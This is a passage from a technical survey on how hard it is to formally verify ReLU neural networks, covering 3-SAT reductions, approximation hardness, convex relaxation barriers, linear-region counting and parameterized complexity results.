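and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. But with ε = 0.1 and x = ½, both ReLUs output 0, and 0 is an allowed value. Sälzer and Lange note that every x from 0 to 1 passes the test, so it excludes nothing. Requiring a positive result would have come much closer to what was intended, since the expression is positive only near the two ends. They also found a flaw in a separate hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign of a number as its truth value. The numbers −3 and −1 have the same sign, but 2 − 3 and 2 − 1 do not, so sums of such values can't stand for logical combinations.

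Katz and colleagues later published an extended version of their paper with their own repair of the hardness proof. According to Sälzer and Lange, the extended version still lacks the bound on the length of the violating input.

### One hidden layer, one output

The network so far has several layers and one output for each b. Sälzer and Lange compress it into a single hidden layer and a single output:

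y = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + ReLU(½ − xᵢ)] − Σ ReLU(1 − s).

The left-hand sum runs over the n switches and the right-hand sum over the m clauses, so the layer has 2n + m units. The pre-condition is that every input lies between 0 and 1, and the target is y = n/2. The sum over the switches is at most n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The sum over the clauses can only lower y, and it is zero only if every clause has s ≥ 1. For the two-clause formula, the target is 1.5, and the output is 1.5 at (1, 0, 0), 1.3 at (0.9, 0, 0), 0.5 at (1, 1, 0), and 0 at (½, ½, ½).

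Suppose each clause involves three different switches. Then the largest possible output is n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 if it doesn't. To prove the second bound, let d be the sum of the distances from the inputs to the nearest whole numbers. These distances lower the sum over the switches by exactly d. Since the formula has no solution, rounding all the inputs gives a setting that breaks at least one clause. That clause's literals all round to 0, so their values before rounding add up to at most d, and the clause's ReLU lowers y by at least 1 − d. The total loss is therefore at least d + (1 − d) = 1.

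Checking whether the output always stays below a single threshold is therefore already hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes this case, with one hidden layer and one output, as previously open. The gap of 1 suggests that it was already settled, at least for input regions that are boxes. The 2024 result is more general because it shows that the problem stays hard for any input region that contains an open set, however small, and for any threshold.

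One might suspect that the proof depends on a special choice of weights. It doesn't. For any positive rational numbers c and d, Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks whose weights and biases all equal −c, 0 or d. If c and d are both 1, the truth values become −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, because the expression

1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

is zero only at those two points. The price is a deeper network, with eight layers, and a pair of inputs for each switch.

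The problem stays NP-hard even if every ReLU receives only one value from the previous layer and the other units just output their weighted sums. Each clause's sum s then becomes its own output, which the target requires to be at least 1, so the only ReLUs left are those that force the inputs to be 0 or 1. Without them, the problem would be an easy linear program. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input and four units per layer.

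These are worst-case results about networks built from a formula. Simple structure or ordinary-looking weights don't guarantee a fast check, but the theorem doesn't show that a network trained to avoid aircraft will be as difficult to check as the hardest formula of the same size.

### The length of safety proofs

An engineer usually hopes that the network never reaches its target. Deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete by the same reduction, because a proof that the network never reaches its target also proves that the formula has no solution.

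The difference between NP and coNP concerns the length of proofs as well as the time needed to find them. Suppose some proof format gave every safe network a proof of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time. Then checking that a network is safe, which is coNP-complete, would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are. If they are right, then in any format whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time, some safe networks have no proof of polynomial length, so no search method could find one.

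A long proof of this kind might go through the activation patterns one by one. When a pattern contains no violation, a short proof can show this by multiplying the conditions of its linear program by suitable numbers and adding them to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. But a network with 300 hidden units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰).

Many safe networks have much shorter proofs, because one argument can cover many patterns. In the tiny network, the first unit receives at least 8 everywhere in the box, so it is always on, which rules out half of the patterns. Katz and colleagues report that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks.

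An engineer can check a verifier's report of a violation more easily than its report that a network is safe. If the verifier finds a violation, it can supply the input, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network once. To trust a report of safety, the engineer needs either a proof, which may be enormous, or confidence that the verifier's code is correct.

### Estimating the worst case

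It is also hard to approximate the largest possible output, even though a rough value would often be enough for an engineer, for example if the threshold has a generous margin.

The single-layer network above already shows it for absolute errors. Its largest output is either n/2 or at most n/2 − 1, so an estimate that is always within 0.4 of the true value would solve 3-SAT. But absolute errors depend on the output's scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 increases the gap from 1 to 1,000 without changing the problem. Relative to n/2, a gap of 1 becomes very small as the number of switches grows.

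Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, constructs a network in which the gap grows with the formula. It has one hidden layer with four units per clause. For a clause with k true literals, three of the units contribute k/3 in total, and if k is at least 1 the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3. Every clause that holds therefore adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and a broken clause adds nothing. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum is

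(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that a setting can break.

The construction then uses Johan Håstad's 2001 theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every setting breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The network's largest output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. An algorithm whose estimates were always within 5% of the true maximum could tell the two kinds apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm achieves this accuracy unless P = NP.

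For deeper networks, estimating the maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Adding one more ReLU to the single-layer network changes the output to ReLU(y − n/2 + 1), whose maximum is 1 if the formula has a solution and 0 if it has none. Even an estimate within a factor of a million would reveal which case holds, because it must be 0 when the maximum is 0 and positive when the maximum is 1. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves a version of this result in which the difficulty depends on the number of inputs.

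Another problem is to find the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier change its answer. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) studies this problem when the size of a change is measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to each number in the input. It shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly ln n for a network with n units, or about 9.2 for 10,000 units.

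A fast algorithm can still compute a sound upper bound on the output, but the bound may be too high to be useful. The theorems imply that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time method of this kind must give a bound that is far too high on some networks.

Small random changes to the weights don't remove the hardness. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The noise could add up over many units, but the gap grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m, and outweighs it. The probability that the answer changes is at most exp(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for 64 clauses. If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently. An adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, so the result doesn't show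 that trained networks are usually hard to check.

### Properties with "for all" and "there exists"

Some requirements don't have the form of a single pre-condition and post-condition. Bollig gives the example of a network that decides on loans and must treat any two applicants alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender. Similarly, a small network may have to make the same decisions as the large one it replaces. These properties compare two runs, but they are no harder to check in principle. An algorithm can combine two copies of the network, or the two different networks, into one and search it for a violation. Bollig also allows statements that mix "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every output there is an input that produces it". All of these properties remain decidable for ReLU networks, by the same translation into linear arithmetic as before.

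The difficulty of these security questions depends on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate in them, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) explains using a theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. A universal trigger is a patch of fixed pixel values that makes an image classifier choose the attacker's category, whatever the rest of the image shows. If the pixel values come from a finite list, deciding whether there exists a patch that works for all images is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, because the patch is short evidence but checking it is itself coNP-complete. Proving that a network has no trigger is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ. An algorithm therefore cannot settle the question in general with only polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier, unless several classes that most researchers believe to be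 different are equal. If the patch may contain any real numbers, the problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but Wurm leaves open whether it is as hard. The obstacle is again that the attacker can use the value ½ to make a switch and its negation both false. Faults in the network's weights lead outside this family of classes, because weights multiply the values that pass through the network, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm proves that deciding whether some small change to the weights can cause a violation is ∃R-complete, even for networks without ReLUs.

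## Why are ReLU functions hard to bound over a continuous set of inputs?

ReLU functions are hard to bound mainly because of the number of affine pieces they can have. Methods that avoid going through the pieces one by one often give loose bounds. The 3-SAT reduction proves that some networks are hard to check, but it gives little idea of this general difficulty. Clavière and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the functions' non-monotonic, non-convex shape and the infinite number of inputs. The shape does contribute, but the infinite number of inputs isn't an obstacle by itself, since a linear program covers infinitely many points at once.

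### How a network loses monotonicity and convexity

A single ReLU is monotonic, because max(0, z) never falls as z rises, and convex, because a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. We keep both properties when we add such functions, multiply them by positive numbers or feed one into another. A network without negative weights therefore computes a convex function that never decreases in any input, whatever its biases are.

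Negative weights on the inputs can make a ReLU function non-monotone. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is convex, but it falls before it rises. Negative weights on the outputs of hidden units can also make the function non-convex, since −ReLU(x) is concave. Even composing convex functions can produce a non-convex one. If we compute |x|, subtract 1 and take the absolute value again, the graph is a W.

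ReLU networks can't easily do without negative weights. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that networks without them cannot even approximate max(x₁, x₂), although this function is monotonic and convex. Raising one input of such a network never reduces the slope in another, but the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ overtakes x₁. A network with a negative weight can compute the function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), an example in Bollig's lecture notes.

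A network with negative weights may still be convex or monotonic on a particular region. The tiny network is both on its box, because the unit with the negative output weight is active throughout the box and contributes only an affine function.

### Folding an interval

A simple function that has neither property over its whole range is the tent,

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

for x between 0 and 1. It isn't monotonic, and it bends the wrong way for a convex function. It rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½, where the second unit switches on and changes the slope from 2 to −2, and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. If the post-condition is that the output is at most ½, both ends of the interval satisfy it and the middle violates it. For the tiny network, checking a single corner of the box was enough. Here checking every corner gives the wrong answer.

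The tent function t has outputs in the same interval as its inputs, so it can be applied to its own output, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and the graph of t(t(x)) forms a complete tent, then t(x) falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1, which forms a second tent. Each further application of t doubles the number of peaks, as Telgarsky shows in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016).

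| Tents in a row | Hidden units | Peaks | Affine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 150 | 300 | about 7 × 10⁴⁴ | about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

Suppose an engineer tests a composition of ten tent functions on the 513 inputs 0, 1/512, 2/512, ..., 1. The output is 0 at every input, but the function reaches 1 between each pair of neighbouring test points.

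Depth causes this growth. An earlier paper by Telgarsky, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), shows that for functions of one variable, adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while composing them can give k·l.

The same reasoning limits the number of pieces along a straight line through the input space of an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 units. On a stretch of the line where no unit in the earlier layers switches, each of the 50 units in the next layer can switch at most once, so they cut the stretch into at most 51 parts. After six layers there are at most 51⁶ pieces, or about 18 billion. If all 300 units were in a single layer, there would be at most 301.

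The network has five inputs, though, and the full input space contains more pieces than any line through it. Fifty flat surfaces can cut five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 parts, so six layers give at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions. This is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, so most of those patterns can never occur. There are still far too many regions to check one by one. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, the bound grows roughly like n^(hd) for d inputs and h hidden layers of n units.

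A network may have far fewer pieces than these bounds allow. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a tent that is only half as high. Its output never exceeds ½, so the next copy uses only its rising half and adds no new fold. Any number of half-height tents in a row therefore gives a single half-height tent, with two pieces. The full-height version needs weights whose size, as the paper measures it, grows exponentially with the number of tents. But Sälzer and Lange's result for weights of −1, 0 and 1 shows that small weights alone don't make a network easy to check.

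### Counting the pieces

Engineers might want to count a network's pieces before trying to check them all, but Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting them is also hard. They also found six definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, some based on activation patterns and others on the function itself. One of their examples is a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The function uses only three affine formulas, −y, 0 and −x, but the network has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

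For a network with one hidden layer, an algorithm can tell in polynomial time whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard under all six definitions. #P is the class of problems of counting solutions, such as counting the switch settings that meet every condition in a list, so a fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. With two or more hidden layers, even telling whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions even to within an exponential factor.

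### What the two properties would make easy

If a network's output never decreases when an input increases, its lowest value over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its highest value is at the opposite corner. Running the network at these two corners gives the exact range, even though a box with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. This also works if the output falls as some inputs increase, provided the engineer knows which ones.

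Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is coNP-complete. The proof takes a network g(z) whose output is positive for some z if a formula has a solution and 0 everywhere if it has none. It then adds an input t that can lower the output only where g is positive, as a unit computing ReLU(g(z) − t) with t ≥ 0 would. The new network's output never decreases as t increases if and only if the formula has no solution.

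A similar argument applies to checking whether a network is convex. The network ReLU(y − n/2 + 1) from the previous section is 0 everywhere in the box unless the formula has a solution, in which case it is 1 at some corner and 0 at the centre. Its negative is then −1 at that corner, 0 at the centre and at most 0 at the opposite corner, which is impossible for a convex function. An algorithm that recognises convex networks would therefore solve 3-SAT. Engineers can avoid this check by restricting the signs of the weights before training. In an input-convex network, for instance, the weights on the outputs of hidden units are never negative, while the weights on the inputs may have either sign.

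A single linear program finds the exact minimum of such a network. It replaces each equation y = ReLU(z) with the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. These allow y to exceed ReLU(z), but a larger y can never lower the network's output, so the minimum stays the same. The size of the linear program depends on the number of units, not the number of linear pieces. For example, |x₁| + … + |xₙ| has 2ⁿ pieces, one for each combination of signs, but needs only 2n units.

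Maximising a convex function over a box can be hard, because the maximum is always at a corner but convexity doesn't tell us which one. Suppose we want to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Give each person an input between 0 and 1, and let the network add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of rivals. The network is convex and has a single hidden layer. Each corner of the box is a way to form the teams, and the output there is the number of separated pairs. A fast algorithm for maximising convex networks would therefore solve maximum cut. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* bases its hardness proof for networks with one hidden layer on a related problem, in which the pairs carry positive or negative weights.

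For an input-convex network, then, it is easy to check that the output never falls below a threshold but hard to check that it never rises above one. This limits how useful convexity would be for a controller like ACAS Xu, which compares five scores. Even if every score were convex, the difference between two of them might not be. The tent, for example, is the difference of two convex functions, 2·ReLU(x) and 4·ReLU(x − ½).

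ReLU networks are hard to bound because they can have so many affine pieces, not because there are infinitely many inputs to check. Networks with a single input variable show this most clearly. If such a network has one hidden layer of 300 units, it divides the line into at most 301 intervals, and a computer can check the affine function on each of them almost instantly. If it has many layers, it can have exponentially many pieces over the same interval of inputs, and checking a bound is NP-complete even with four units per layer.

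A function with many pieces can still be easy to bound. Each tent maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself, so 150 tents in a row do too, which bounds all 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ pieces at once. If a function is convex, we can also find its minimum without checking every piece. Most networks have no such structure, so verifiers need a general way to bound many pieces together.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way is interval arithmetic. It gives each unit a lower and an upper bound and passes these bounds from layer to layer, which takes little more work than running the network twice. For the tent, with x between 0 and 1, it works like this:

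- ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, so 2·ReLU(x) is between 0 and 2.
- ReLU(x − ½) is between 0 and ½, so 4·ReLU(x − ½) is between 0 and 2.
- The difference is therefore between −2 and 2.

The true range is from 0 to 1. An output of 2 would need x to be 1 in the first term and at most ½ in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't record that both terms contain the same x. This is called the dependency problem, and it affects even x − x, for which interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

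The error grows with every layer, because each tent starts from the loose bounds of the one before:

| Tents in a row | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −6 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | −14 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | −2,046 to 1,024 | 0 to 1 |

The same problem can arise when analyzing a control loop over several steps. If the analysis keeps only a box around the plant's possible states, it loses the relations between the state variables, such as which positions go with which headings.

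How loose the bounds are depends on how the network computes its function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that every monotonic piecewise-linear function of one variable can be computed by a network for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on every input interval. They also cite an earlier proof that no such network exists for |x|. But if a small error is acceptable, a suitable network exists for every continuous function on a bounded region. Engineers can train networks to have tight interval bounds, but according to Baader and colleagues this makes them much less accurate.

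### The triangle relaxation

A more precise method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a unit receives a number z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The graph of y = ReLU(z) is a bent line from (l, 0) to (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three points as its corners, which consists of all points with

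y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The line in the last inequality runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). If z can't change sign, the unit is affine on the region and needs no triangle. Replacing every other ReLU with its triangle turns the network into one linear program, whose size is proportional to the number of units. This program is a relaxation because it allows every input-output pair the network can produce and some it can't.

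For the tent, the triangle relaxation gives the exact output range, 0 to 1. The first unit is always on, so it outputs x. The second unit receives x − ½, which is between −½ and ½, so the triangle limits its output y to at most x/2. The network outputs 2x − 4y, which is therefore at least 0. The other two sides of the triangle, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − ½, keep the network's output at or below t(x), which is at most 1.

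It stops being exact when several units depend on the same inputs in different ways. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs are between −1 and 1. This function is convex, so its maximum is at a corner of the square, and trying all four corners shows that the maximum is 2. Both units receive numbers between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4. The triangles say that each unit's output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

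(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2,

which is at most 3. The linear program does reach 3, for example at (1, 0). There each unit receives 1 and should output 1, but the triangle allows 1.5. A verifier that uses only triangles therefore can't prove that the output is always at most 2.5, although this is true.

### The convex barrier

In 2019 it wasn't clear whether better algorithms could make such relaxations much tighter. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of fast, seemingly very different verifiers couldn't give tighter bounds for ReLU networks than the linear program that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

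They then spent more than 22 CPU-years solving these linear programs exactly for image classifiers, to measure how much tighter the bounds were than those from faster methods. They looked for the smallest change to an image's pixels that could make a classifier change its answer. The relaxation proves that changes up to a certain size are harmless, while an attack algorithm finds a larger, harmful change. The changes found by attacks were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest changes proved harmless, and solving the linear programs exactly hardly narrowed the gap. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, but a large gap also remained when Salman and colleagues compared the relaxation's bounds on the error rate under attack with exact answers for some networks.

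Baader and colleagues later proved that for some functions, no finite ReLU network gives exact triangle bounds on every box. Their example is again max(x₁, x₂). If it is computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2, but the true maximum is 1. Every other finite ReLU network for this function also has inexact bounds on some box. To prove this, they choose a point on the line x₁ = x₂ and a neighbourhood so small that each unit either stays on or off throughout it or switches exactly on that line. Within this neighbourhood, the network's triangle bounds can't be tighter than those of a formula with a single ReLU, which are inexact as in the example. Because the function is monotonic, running the network once at (1, 1) gives the exact maximum, but the triangle relaxation doesn't use monotonicity.

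### Looking past the barrier

The triangle describes how a unit's output depends on the weighted sum z, but not how it depends on the separate inputs that make up z. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, therefore work out the tightest convex region for a unit's output together with all its inputs, when those inputs come from a box. For the function f above, their method adds the inequalities

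ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂,

which hold because x₁ is at most 1. The sum of the right-hand sides is 2, which is the exact maximum. The same kind of inequality, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, also corrects the bound for max(x₁, x₂) from 3/2 to 1.

A unit with 50 inputs can have up to about 3 × 10¹⁵ of these inequalities, but the linear program doesn't need them all at once. Given a candidate solution, an algorithm can find an inequality that the solution violates, or confirm that there is none, in time proportional to the number of inputs. On image classifiers, even a simplified, fast version of the method verified more cases than the best possible method based on triangles. But the method still assumes that a unit's inputs vary independently within a box, which is usually false after the first layer.

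The next step is to relax several units together. A multi-neuron relaxation computes a convex region for a group of units, and in the extreme case for a whole layer at once. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that even this extreme version isn't exact. Their example takes x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 and computes

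u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

The pairs (u₁, u₂) that can occur form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The minimum output on this set is 1. But a convex region that contains the tips of both spikes must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation of the first layer therefore includes a point that the network can never reach, and relaxing the later layers separately can't remove it, so the lower bound is at most 0. Larger output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

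Mao and colleagues show that relaxing several layers together also fails, even if the relaxation can treat 99% of the network's layers as a single block. Between the layers that compute u₁ and u₂ and those that compute the output, they insert a long series of layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, no block contains both ends, and the relaxation still includes the false point (1, 1). Only a block containing the whole network works in every case, and finding the tightest convex region for a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues call this limit the universal convex barrier and have formalised their proofs in Lean.

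Unlike the NP-hardness results, their theorem doesn't depend on computing time. If P = NP, an exact polynomial-time verifier would exist, but these relaxations would remain just as inexact. But the theorem covers only verifiers that apply a fixed relaxation once to the original network. Mao and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent version for which the layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on a given input region. Their construction requires the exact minimum and maximum in advance, so it can't be used to find them.

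Dividing the input region is more practical, and the best exact verifiers do this. In the example with the spikes, we can split the square into four smaller regions according to which of the two first-layer units are on. In each region, the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a convex set, either the triangle, one of the two spikes or the single point (0, 0), and the relaxation no longer includes (1, 1). The lowest of the four bounds is 1, which is exact. Relaxing whole layers never requires more parts than relaxing units one at a time, and for some networks it requires exponentially fewer. But in the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of units.

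## Which restrictions on the network make checking it easy?

Checking a ReLU network is easy if it has both few inputs and few hidden layers. Neither restriction is enough on its own. The single-layer networks built from 3-SAT formulas are hard to check because they have one input for every variable, and deep networks are hard to check even with a single input. This matters for control because many controllers have only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have five.

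### Few inputs and few layers

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat surface in the input space. With d inputs, n such surfaces cut the space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n surfaces. For 300 units this is 45,151 regions with two inputs and about 20 billion with five. Each region takes one linear program to check. At a millisecond per program, a thousand processors would get through 20 billion of them in under six hours.

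In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo, Hertrich and Stargalla extend this method to deeper networks. Their algorithm cuts each region of the first layer along the surfaces where units of the second layer switch, throws away the empty parts and moves on to the next layer. For h hidden layers of n units each, the running time is about n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the instance. That is polynomial if h and d are fixed.

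The problem is the size of the exponent, which is 30 for an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers. Unrolling the control loop over 20 steps produces at least 120 hidden layers and raises the exponent to at least 600.

Some deep networks are easier to check because of their structure. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), James Ferlez and Yasser Shoukry proved that, when the number of inputs is fixed, verification takes polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and for two-level lattice networks. A two-level lattice network sorts N affine functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group and outputs the largest of these minima. Any two distinct functions are equal along at most one flat surface. These surfaces, at most N(N − 1)/2 of them, cut the input space into regions where the order of the functions never changes, so the network outputs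 the same function throughout each region. With d inputs there are at most about N^(2d) regions, even though ReLU units need several layers to compute the minima and maxima.

For this architecture, checking that the output never exceeds a threshold c is easy with any number of inputs. The output exceeds c only if all the functions in some group exceed c, and one linear program per group can test that. But checking that the output never falls below c is NP-hard if the number of inputs isn't fixed. The output falls below c only if every group has at least one function below c, just as a 3-SAT formula is satisfied only if every clause has at least one true literal.

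### Can the number of inputs stay out of the exponent?

For N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of N^d is 10³⁰ steps, while 2^d · N² is about a billion. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) · N^c, where f can be any function but c doesn't depend on d.

An earlier paper had found such an algorithm for a related question about networks with one hidden layer, whether two different inputs can give the same output. But Froese and colleagues prove that checking whether the output of one of these networks can be positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

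W[1] is a class of problems with a parameter. A typical member is the problem of deciding whether a social network contains k people who are all friends with one another, with k as the parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] can be translated into it with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. If a W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in W[1] would be too, and most researchers doubt that they all are.

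The reduction from 3-SAT can't show this, because the number of inputs to its network grows with the formula. Froese and colleagues start from a version of the friends problem in which the task is to decide whether one person can be chosen from each of k departments so that all k are friends with one another. Their network has one input per department, however many people there are.

Each person gets a whole number as a label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. Suppose the three departments have the labels {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21}, and the friendships are 1–4, 1–13, 4–13 and 2–8. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

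- For each department, a term that is 1 if the input is exactly the label of someone in that department. It falls to 0 within a distance of 1/8.
- For each pair of departments, a term that is 1 if the two inputs add up to the sum of two friends' labels. It falls to 0 within a distance of 1/4.

Three ReLUs are enough for each spike. If z is the distance from the label, with its sign, the first kind is

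8·ReLU(z + 1/8) − 16·ReLU(z) + 8·ReLU(z − 1/8).

The input (1, 4, 13) scores 3 for the labels and 3 for the sums 5, 14 and 17, for the maximum total of 6. The input (2, 8, 13) scores 3 for the labels but only 1 for the sums, because 15 and 21 aren't sums of two friends' labels. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable group exists. If none exists, every input makes at least one term 0, so the output is always at least 1 below that value. All the spikes fit into one hidden layer because a sum of two inputs is an affine function.

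More layers also make the problem harder in this sense. With h hidden layers, the problem is W[h]-hard, where W[h] is the h-th in a sequence of classes that researchers believe get larger at every level. The level is roughly the number of large AND and OR gates a signal passes through in a logic circuit, and a network's layers can imitate such gates.

### After the exponential time hypothesis

Froese and colleagues also derive a stronger bound from the exponential time hypothesis about 3-SAT. If the hypothesis were true, the exponent of N would have to grow in proportion to d, and going through the regions one by one would be essentially optimal. The hypothesis was disproved a month after their paper, so this bound no longer follows.

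Much of it probably survives in a weaker form. We can turn a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into the friends problem by splitting the clauses into k departments. Each department gets one person for every setting of the switches in its clauses that satisfies all of those clauses, which gives at most 7^(m/k) people. Two people are friends if their settings agree. With k about √m, a verifier that could check one-hidden-layer networks in time N^√d would solve 3-SAT in about exp(C·m^(3/4)) steps for some constant C. When m is proportional to n, that is much faster than the new algorithm's exp(n/√log n). A verifier that fast would be very surprising, but an exponent slightly smaller than d is now conceivable.

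The W[1]-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis. But the hypothesis would have implied that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, so there is now one less reason to believe this.

### The link to zonotopes

The same theorem settles a question in geometry. A zonotope is the set of all points you can get by picking one point from each of several line segments and adding them. For example, the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) produce the unit square. Engineers in robotics and control often need to know whether one zonotope lies inside another.

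The largest value of y·x for y on the segment from 0 to w is ReLU(w·x). A sum of ReLUs without biases therefore measures how far the zonotope formed by adding these segments extends in the direction x. After rescaling, a network with one hidden layer and no biases is a difference of two such sums, so its output is positive for some x exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second.

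The diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies inside the unit square, which proves that

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

is never positive. The segment from (0, 0) to (1.2, 1) sticks out to the right, and accordingly ReLU(1.2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) is 0.2 at (1, 0).

Adding one input to the friends network can remove its biases, so Froese and colleagues conclude that deciding whether one zonotope isn't contained in another is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the dimension. The obvious algorithm checks each corner of the inner zonotope, and a zonotope built from n segments in d dimensions can have about n^(d−1) corners.

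### One input and many layers

A deep network can be hard to check even if it has only one numerical input. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) state this as a lemma in *Additive Models Explained*. They study models that add up several small networks, each with one input, and the lemma helps them show that explaining such a model's decisions can be hard. The idea is to store the settings of n switches in the binary digits of one input between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1 and have the first layers extract the digits.

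Their printed proof contains errors. One formula, ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1), is supposed to equal 1 for all x between 0 and 1, but it equals 1 − x there. The result is still correct, because Froese and colleagues prove it with a similar construction. A binary version of theirs extracts the leading digit of a three-digit number x with

a = 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 4),

which is 0 up to 3.5 and 1 from 4 onwards. The network then passes on the remainder x − 4a and extracts the next two digits in the same way, with steps that end at 2 and 1. For x = 5 the digits are 1, 0 and 1.

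Because a ReLU network is continuous, the digits can't jump from 0 to 1. At x = 3.75 all three are ½, which is the false solution that Sälzer and Lange had to exclude in the 3-SAT reduction. Their fix also works here, because if the extracted digits are fed into their single-layer network, its output reaches the target only when every digit is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A single real input can therefore replace n separate inputs, but the network needs roughly n extra layers.

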